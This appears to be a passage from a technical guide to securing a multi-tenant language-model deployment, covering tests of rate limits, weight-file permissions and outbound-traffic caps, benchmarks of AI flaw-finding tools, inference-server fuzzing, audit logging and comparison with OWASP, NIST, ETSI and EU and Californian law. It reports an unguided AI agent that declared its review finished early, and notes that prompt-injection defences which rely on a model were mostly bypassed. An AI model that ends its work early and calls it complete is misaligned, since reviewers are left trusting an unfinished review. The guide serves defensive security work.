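Each limit needs its own test, because the strictest one blocks requests before the others take effect. To test the insurer's allowance of 60 requests a minute, the tester lifts the limit on simultaneous requests for a test account and sends 250 short requests within a second, spread across all four copies of the gateway. About 60 should succeed. If about 240 do, each copy is keeping its own count. To test the spending cap without spending $300, the tester can set a $1 cap on a test key and then try to raise the cap with that key.

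To test storage permissions, the tester tries to read one byte of a weight file using each identity that should not have access to the weights, such as a support engineer's login. This shows whether the identity has read permission without creating another copy of the weights. Write access is safer to test on a dummy file in the same folder, provided the file inherits the folder's permissions. The tester should also alter one byte in a spare copy of the model and confirm that the inference server rejects it.

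To test the limit on outbound traffic, the tester sends 1 GB of random data from the inference server to a company-owned machine outside the protected network. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, the transfer should take at least 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. If it takes 8 seconds, the connection is running at 1 Gbit/s and the limit isn't working. The tester also checks that someone received an alarm about the transfer.

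### What a scanner can't know

A company may not be able to rely on a scanner instead of writing and running these tests. In its entry on CWE-862, MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis, in which a tool reads the code without running it, as "Limited". It rates manual analysis as "Moderate" and warns that people may not cover all the code in the time they have. Only a review of the architecture or design gets "High", and that rating comes from a 2014 survey of detection techniques, so it predates tools that use language models.

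A scanner that runs against a live server can list the endpoints that answer without a credential, but it can't determine which ones the company meant to leave open. A health check that replies "running" to anyone may be intentionally open. A list of models might be public at one company and confidential at another, even if the code is identical. If the scanner reports every open endpoint, it raises false alarms about the intentional ones, and if it reports none, it misses the flaws. It needs the company's policy, which the permission table sets out as a list of who may do what. Dharmaadi and colleagues note that ZAP and Burp Suite, two popular testing tools, have the user supply such a list.

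Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, compare a missing access check with SQL injection, in which a caller's text becomes part of a database command. SQL injection is a mistake in every application, so one rule can find it anywhere. But code that returns an invoice by its number is correct if everyone shares invoices and wrong if each invoice belongs to one account.

Pattern-based rules can detect some missing authorisation checks, but they fail when the code never mentions the check. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of programs that run AI agents, found that some CWE-639 flaws involve a named checking function that a rule can look for. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) concludes that such rules can't detect missing authorisation checks, which is slightly too strong.

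### How many flaws the tools find

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 authorisation flaws that developers had disclosed and fixed in 25 open-source web applications. They ran two rule-based scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the vulnerable versions. Neither found any of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports. An AI agent told only to look for flaws found 3.

Their own system, ABSENTIA, uses the same model as that agent and found 19. It first lists every route, which is a combination of address and action that the application accepts. The model then takes one route at a time. It works out what the route should guarantee, finds the code that should enforce this, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. ABSENTIA also reported two of the 19 flaws in the repaired versions of the code, so 17 is the fairer score.

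The unguided agent failed mostly because it stopped early. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the agent used an average of 59 of its permitted 200 steps. In 24 of the 30 runs, it treated the job as finished and stopped. A person reviewing code can make the same mistake, and a checklist of routes helps in both cases.

Semgrep (2026), the company that makes the scanner of the same name, tested a newer product that combines rules with a language model. It compared the product with Claude Security, running Anthropic's Mythos model, and OpenAI's Codex Security, using 275 hand-checked labels in four code repositories.

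| Tool | Tested by | Known flaws found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Duarte and colleagues | 0 of 30 | Not measured |
| Semgrep's rules | Duarte and colleagues | 0 of 30 | Not measured |
| Unguided agent | Duarte and colleagues | 3 of 30 | 74% |
| ABSENTIA | Duarte and colleagues | 19 of 30 | 51% |
| Semgrep Multimodal | Semgrep | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | Semgrep | 13.9% | 80.1% |
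| Codex Security | Semgrep | 11.3% | Not given |

Both teams rated their own tools on their own benchmarks, and the flaws differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank tools across the two studies. Both studies show that most of the flaws a tool reports can be real even when it misses most of the flaws present, so a short, accurate report from such a tool is poor evidence that an application is safe.

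The share of reports judged correct in the ABSENTIA study also depends on who judged them. A language model confirmed 51 per cent of ABSENTIA's reports. In a smaller sample, the model confirmed 50 per cent, while a human reviewer who couldn't see its verdicts confirmed 42 per cent. With about 77 reports per application, the company would have to dismiss roughly 40 false ones.

Results also vary between runs. On the eight smallest applications, ABSENTIA found 68 per cent of the flaws in an average run, but it found only half of the flaws in every one of the five runs. If a second run doesn't report a flaw, that therefore doesn't prove the repair worked. The median run cost $44, cheap enough to repeat before a major release.

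Older results were worse. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, Claude Code made 59 reports about access to other users' objects, of which 13 were correct. Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), counted 15 real flaws and 93 false alarms. Both studies used simple instructions and models that are well out of date.

The company should use these tools to find places to look, and use its 78 tests to decide whether access control works. The tests encode the access policy, which the tools have to infer. However, the tools may find a route that nobody put in the table.

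### Faults between valid requests

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a fuzzer, GRIEF, that tests what happens when many permitted requests arrive together, which neither the permission tests nor the code scanners do. Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs to see what breaks. GRIEF varies whole schedules of requests: which ones overlap, when a caller cancels, and which adapters are in use. It keeps the schedules that cause strange behaviour and varies them again.

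A model may choose differently between two tokens that are almost equally likely, so a strange answer doesn't prove a fault. GRIEF replays the requests under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. If the original token was almost as likely as the new one in the replay, GRIEF dismisses the case. If the replay gives the new token a probability of 95 per cent and the original 0.1 per cent, something other than chance changed the answer.

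The researchers ran the fuzzer for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another inference server. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type accounts for only 13:

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's answer | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows others severely | 4 | 2 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 2 | 1 |

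The seven faults in the first row concern isolation between requests. In one of them, CVE-2026-7141, the server reused stale results from its cache. A model correctly answered 87 to an arithmetic problem when it ran alone, but answered 63 in all ten trials alongside the request that triggered the fault. The reply was fluent and the server reported no error. A request from the law firm's program could therefore give the insurer a wrong figure in a claim.

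This fault seems to threaten the correctness of answers more than their secrecy. When the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same, so the attacker's words weren't leaking into them. This doesn't rule out leaks in cases they didn't replay.

In one experiment, a single client almost stopped eight others for 47 minutes. Only 16 of their requests received a first token, whereas 3,618 had completed in the period before. A rate limit of eight simultaneous requests would not have helped, because the client never had more than one in progress. The company would need to find out which request settings cause such slowdowns and restrict them.

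These results come from two servers and mostly from one very small model, and no fuzzer can prove that a server has no remaining faults. The company can still make the same basic comparison by sending a fixed set of the insurer's test prompts with no other traffic, repeating them during heavy traffic from the law firm's test account, and investigating any answer that changes by more than a near tie would explain. It should do this after every server update.

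### What the log has to record

Each log entry should record who did what, so that someone investigating a failed test or a real intrusion does not have to guess.

| Field | What it lets an investigator work out |
|---|---|
| Time the request arrived and finished | Which requests overlapped |
| A request number that every program passes on | Which call at the gateway caused this read in the store |
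| Person or program, and the number of the credential | Who acted, and which key to cancel |
| Tenant and role at that moment | What the caller was then allowed to do |
| Network address | Whether the request came from an unusual place |
| Operation, object and the object's owner | Whose data the caller reached |
| Decision, and the version of the rules behind it | Why the server allowed or refused it |
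| Ticket or approval number | Whether a support engineer had a reason |
| Model and adapter versions | Which files the server was using |
| Tokens or bytes returned | How much data left |

The log should include successful requests as well as refusals, because a missing check never refuses a request. It should identify each credential by its number and never contain the secret itself. Prompts and answers should stay in the conversation store, because the ownership checks there would not cover a copy in the log.

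One of the crashes in Zhao and colleagues' work shows why the times and adapter names are worth keeping. It came some time after the requests that caused it, and the server's log recorded ordinary, successful replies until just before the crash. The researchers could explain it only because the fuzzer had saved the exact order, timing and adapter of every request.

The log needs a test too. After a test run, a colleague who didn't take part picks a request number and tries to reconstruct from the log alone who sent the request, what it touched and whether the server allowed it. If the gateway identifies the caller but the store's entry names only the gateway, and the two share no request number, the colleague won't be able to link that entry to the caller.

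### From a failed test to a repair

Suppose a tester uses the insurer's test account to request the law firm's test adapter and receives it. The tester confirms this by comparing the received file's fingerprint with the adapter's. The log shows a valid insurer key, the operation "download an adapter", an object belonging to the law firm, and the decision "allowed".

The company keeps each customer's adapters in a folder, and the request names both the folder and the adapter. A developer reads the handler:

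```
download_adapter(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)
    if not table_allows(role_on_record(caller), "download an adapter"):
        refuse()
    folder = find_folder(request.folder_id)
    if folder is missing or folder.owner != tenant_on_record(caller):
        refuse()
    return find_adapter(request.adapter_id)
```

The handler checks who owns the folder, then fetches the adapter by its number alone, without confirming that the adapter is in that folder. Semgrep describes this as a recurring pattern, in which a program checks one object and acts on another that supposedly belongs to the first. It also warns reviewers about code that passes along the caller's name only to log it, which can look like a check.

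Under the classification procedure, the server knew who was calling and did make an ownership check, but the check covered the wrong object. The caller reached someone else's adapter by supplying its identifier, so the label is CWE-639. The repair replaces the last line with one that looks for the adapter only inside the folder the handler has checked:

```
    adapter = find_adapter(request.adapter_id, in_folder=folder.id)
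    if adapter is missing:
        refuse()
    return adapter
```

If a language model writes the repair, the company should test it especially carefully. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that models on their own repaired an average of 38 per cent of 46 real flaws in one attempt. The best coding agent repaired 79 per cent. The models mainly struggled to work out what the policy should be, so a developer may get a better result by including the relevant row of the permission table in the prompt.

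The tester then repeats the request that failed the test, which the server should now refuse, and tries it in the other direction, as the law firm. The insurer must still be able to download its own adapter. The permanent test has to pair the insurer's own folder with the law firm's adapter, because the original handler would have refused a request that named both the law firm's folder and its adapter, and that test would have passed even before the repair.

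The tester then reruns the full set of tests, because the repair may have broken something else. The developer searches the other handlers for the same pattern, and an investigator searches the old logs for any successful download in which the caller's tenant differs from the adapter's owner. Any such download means that one customer already has another customer's file, and the company has to tell the owner.

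## Comparing a deployment with published requirements

The company's tests compare the deployment with the company's own permission table. The insurer's auditor will probably also want to know how the deployment compares with a published standard or a law. Several documents deal with access to AI models, but some are only advice, and others are written for companies much larger than this one. An assessor has to establish whether a document is binding, and on whom, before judging the deployment against it.

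### Advice from OWASP and MITRE

OWASP is a volunteer community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its API Security Top 10 lists common flaws in the interfaces that programs use to call each other. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes the release notes for the 2023 edition, which describe it as a "forward-looking awareness document". The list is voluntary, and a supplier that claims to comply can only mean that it looked for the listed flaws.

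The list begins with broken object level authorisation, the flaw that lets the insurer read the law firm's conversations. A summary on APIsecurity.io, *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, advises developers to check permission on every request that reaches the database, write tests for this flaw, and take identifiers from the session instead of trusting the caller. The session can supply the tenant's identity but not a conversation's number.

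Three other entries in Akamai's *What Is OWASP API Top 10* match flaws in the example deployment or in LiteLLM. The first is missing limits on resources, which can stop a service or raise its costs. The second is faulty checks on individual fields, such as the password hashes that LiteLLM returned. The third is faulty checks on whole functions, such as changing the configuration.

OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models and announced a new edition on 2 September (OWASP, 2026). Zhou and colleagues compare the previous edition with other frameworks in their November 2026 review. That edition includes "Unbounded Consumption", numbered LLM10, which covers running up someone's bill and copying a model through its interface. A supplier that cites LLM10 should name the edition, because OWASP can renumber the entries.

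MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which is also advisory, describes techniques for attacking AI systems and suggests mitigations. These include making users prove their identity before they use a live model, restricting access to stored models, and limiting how many queries each user can send.

### Standards from NIST and ETSI

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and other organisations may adopt it. Each control's code shows its type, such as AC for access control, AU for logging, and SC for protecting systems and communications. A baseline is the set of controls selected for a system of low, moderate or high impact.

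NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) issued for discussion an outline of the first, which covers predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June, but on 20 October its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only a concept paper and that outline. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaces "artificial intelligence" with that term in federal usage, so a search for the old name may miss later drafts. Overlays for language models and for model developers are due later, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until NIST finishes an overlay for AI, no supplier can truthfully claim to meet a final version.

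The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, sets out 13 principles for the life of an AI system. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Several requirements directly concern access. Developers and operators "shall evaluate their organization's access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures" to secure interfaces, models and data. Developers who offer an interface to outside customers must apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". Operators must log what the system and its users do.

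The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, lists no directives or regulations for the standard, which suggests that meeting it doesn't create a legal presumption of complying with the EU AI Act.

### Duties in European and Californian law

According to a review by Zhou and colleagues, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Each article applies only to a limited group of systems or models, so Zhou and colleagues rate the Act as only partly covering the confidentiality of models and data.

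Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. If the insurer used the model to price health insurance for people in the EU, the system would probably be high-risk. The Act's duties start on different dates for different systems, so an assessor should check the date as well as the category.

Providers of general-purpose AI can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its security section lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as recording where every copy is, restricting access and encrypting the files. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

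California's SB 53 places a security duty on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for this protection. A theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, whereas Anthropic's June proposal counts the theft itself.

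### What each document covers

In the table, "named" means the document mentions the control, and "implied" means a broader duty includes it. The column for callers covers authentication and permission checks at endpoints.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Callers | Weights | Limits on use | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP API Security Top 10 (2023) | Advice | Nobody | Named | No | Named | No |
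| OWASP list for language-model applications (2025) | Advice, replaced in September 2026 | Nobody | Implied | Implied | Named | No |
| MITRE ATLAS mitigations | Advice | Nobody | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalogue of controls | US federal agencies | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Draft outline | Nobody yet | Named | Named | Implied | Named |
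| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Those who agree to it | Named, except authentication | Named | Named | Named |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Mainly their providers | Implied | Implied | No | Named |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Providers of models with systemic risk | Implied | Implied | No | No |
| EU code, security part | Voluntary code | Signatories | Named | Named, if unreleased | Named | Named |
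| California's SB 53 | Law | The largest developers | No | Named, if unreleased | No | No |

The company in the example deployment is probably too small for SB 53 or Article 55 to apply, so its contracts are likely to matter more. If its contract with the law firm names EN 304 223, the company owes the law firm everything the standard requires, even though no regulator will enforce it.

### Gaps in the documents

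OWASP's API list is the only document in the table with a separate category for access to another customer's object. ETSI's provisions don't mention tenants, so a company could work through all of them without testing whether the insurer can open the law firm's conversations. Leaks through a shared cache get even less attention. Zhou and colleagues found only one published defence against people who learn about others from timing or network traffic, and its developers had tested it only on open-source servers. They conclude that the field still needs a definition of tenant isolation that doesn't depend on guessing which text is sensitive.

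None of the documents gives a figure for a rate limit or a spending cap, and NIST leaves many values in its controls for each organisation to choose. An assessor should therefore ask how the company chose its numbers, since a limit as high as a million requests a second would protect nothing. Research offers little help with this. Zhou and colleagues point out that none of the 50 defences in the review addresses the abuse of computing resources, although OWASP and ATLAS both list it as a risk.

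The wording of EN 304 223 is also weaker for other companies' systems. A company has to investigate an external provider before working with it, but only "should" make sure that the provider follows the standard. The standard also uses "should" for contracts with cloud services. A questionnaire could satisfy the requirement to investigate, and it might well have missed the flaw through which contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models.

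Customers also cannot check the provider's usage records. None of the frameworks that Zhou and colleagues compare requires providers to let customers confirm which model answered them or check the token count on their bill. The insurer would use the same usage figures to detect a stolen key, so an error in them could hide a theft as well as inflate the bill.

### The example deployment under ETSI's standard

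Suppose the company has repaired the seven classified findings from its review, and the deployment has passed all 156 tests of the gateway and the inference server. The limits on use work, and a colleague has reconstructed a request from the log. Some work remains:

- The company has set a limit of 10 Mbit/s on outbound traffic but never tested it.
- The support engineers' assistant can open any conversation, although its prompt tells it to stay with the current customer.
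- The contract for backup storage promises only "reasonable security".

*European Standards and conformity assessment*, from CEN, another European standards organisation, divides an assessment into selecting what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, deciding, and stating the result. A written policy is easy to gather but usually fails the review, because it records only what the company intended. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with EN 304 223.

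Under ETSI's definitions, the company is both a developer, because it adapts a model, and a system operator, because it runs one. It therefore has the duties of both.

| Duty in EN 304 223 | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that only appears to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify measures to secure interfaces and models (5.2.2-1) | The permission table, with dated results of the 156 tests | A signed access policy | Met |
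| Control attacks through the interface (5.2.2-2) | A test in which the four gateways share one count | A settings file that says "60 a minute" | Met |
| Protect confidential weights in proportion (5.2.1-4.2) | A list of every copy, refused attempts to read them, and a timed transfer | A supplier's statement that it encrypts its disks | Not shown |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6) | A refused attempt by the assistant to open the law firm's conversation during work for the insurer | The instruction in the assistant's prompt | Not met |
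| Test before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Results for the version and settings now in use | A scanner report with no findings | Met |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | A request that someone reconstructed from the log alone | A page of sample entries | Met |
| Use cloud contracts that support these duties (5.2.2-6, recommended) | A clause that names the access checks and gives the company the test results | The supplier's general security certificate | Missing |

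Read literally, the duty on access control only requires the company to evaluate its controls and identify suitable measures, which it could do in a document. An assessor should still ask for test results, because the measures are meant to secure the interfaces and models, and a measure that the server doesn't enforce can't do that. The separate duty to test before deployment supports asking for these results.

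For the weights, "not shown" is a fairer finding than "not met". The limit on outbound traffic may work perfectly, and a timed transfer would show whether it does. The supplier's statement about encryption is not enough evidence, because it doesn't cover which logins can read the files.

The assistant fails more clearly, because its permissions allow it to open everything regardless of its prompt. The company has to enforce the restriction in the program that fetches conversations.

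ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them for breaches, so an operator can meet the requirement without noticing an intruder. At METR, an attacker used a stolen key for three weeks before anyone noticed. The insurer may therefore want its contract to require regular log review.

### The same deployment under NIST's draft

NIST's outline covers a different kind of AI, but its questions about access suit this deployment well, and answering them reveals a problem that checking ETSI's duties did not. If the gateway still uses a single credential that opens both customers' conversations, all 156 tests can pass because the gateway's own code refuses the wrong customer.

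Under the least-privilege control, AC-06, an organisation authorises "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines". The gateway's credential exceeds that minimum whenever the gateway is working for only one customer. To satisfy the control, the company could issue a credential for each tenant and show that the insurer's credential can't be used to fetch the law firm's conversations from the store. A role diagram would not be enough, because it would show who the callers are but not what access the programs have.

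NIST also suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs. To support its claim to have separate identities, the company can try to change a dummy weight file with the backup program's login and record the refusal. It should also compare each identity's permissions with the ones that identity has used over the past few months. An unused permission may be unnecessary, though a program that restores backups might need one only once a year.

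The untested traffic limit also relates to SC-07(10), the control for preventing exfiltration, which is not in NIST's moderate baseline. A supplier that claims to meet the baseline has therefore not promised this protection, and the customer has to ask for it separately. NIST's outline extends the control to information that leaves through ordinary use of the model, so a timed transfer would test only part of the control. The company would also need to test whether repeated queries can extract training data or details of the model.

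Control SC-05(03) calls for monitoring that detects unusual activity and leads to a response. A dashboard shows only that the company collects the figures. A record of an alarm from the transfer test would be better evidence, if it shows when the alarm reached a person and what that person did.

NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlay already has the moderate baseline in place, so the controls in the outline add to a much longer list. A company that checked only the additions could miss ordinary faults, such as shared passwords.

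The assessor should specify in the final statement which parts of the deployment the evidence covers. Zhou and colleagues warn that a guarantee proven for one layer may not hold when that layer is combined with another. For example, a server could keep a customer's text in protected memory but still reveal through a shared cache that somebody had sent it.

### Specific controls or outcomes

The assessor had to decide what "appropriate" and "proportionate" mean, and another assessor might have decided differently. People have long disagreed about whether a requirement should prescribe a control or only state the result. CEN illustrates the two styles with "at least 300 h watertight" and "safe".

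People who favour specific controls want requirements that anyone can check. Two assessors will agree on whether a server compares a conversation's owner with the caller, but they may not agree on whether its protection is proportionate. If each company devises its own way to show that its protection is proportionate, assessors have to learn a new argument every time, and customers can't compare suppliers. Specific controls also help small companies that can't afford to work out their own. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to judge its existing protection proportionate.

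The argument for stating outcomes is that deployments differ widely and the technology changes quickly. A daily cap of $2,000 would be generous for the insurer but might stop METR's research. A rule that prescribes a method can also keep a weak method in use. Zhou and colleagues report that independent testers have bypassed most defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data. If a standard had prescribed one of those defences, companies would have bought it and stopped looking for something better once they met the standard.

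Existing documents mix the two. The EU code names measures and lets signatories replace them with equivalents, though someone then has to judge whether the replacement is equivalent. NIST names controls and leaves many of their values open. Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, describes how an organisation can turn the outcomes in a law into criteria that it checks continuously. Continuous checks give the assessor recent evidence instead of last year's report, but they still depend on someone choosing good criteria.

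Access control requirements should prescribe the check and its test, and let the operator set rate limits and output caps. Comparing an object's owner with the caller has long been sound practice in services with more than one customer, and it doesn't depend on how the model works. Suitable limits and caps vary with the customer and the size of the model, so a fixed figure would soon be wrong for some customers or models. The operator should still have to state its figures, explain them and demonstrate that they work.

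The insurer could write these requirements into its contract now. The company would check that the caller owns the object on every request for a stored object, test this check in both directions before each release, and give the insurer the dated results. It would also state the insurer's daily spending cap, show that the gateway enforces it, and report any change to the cap within a day.
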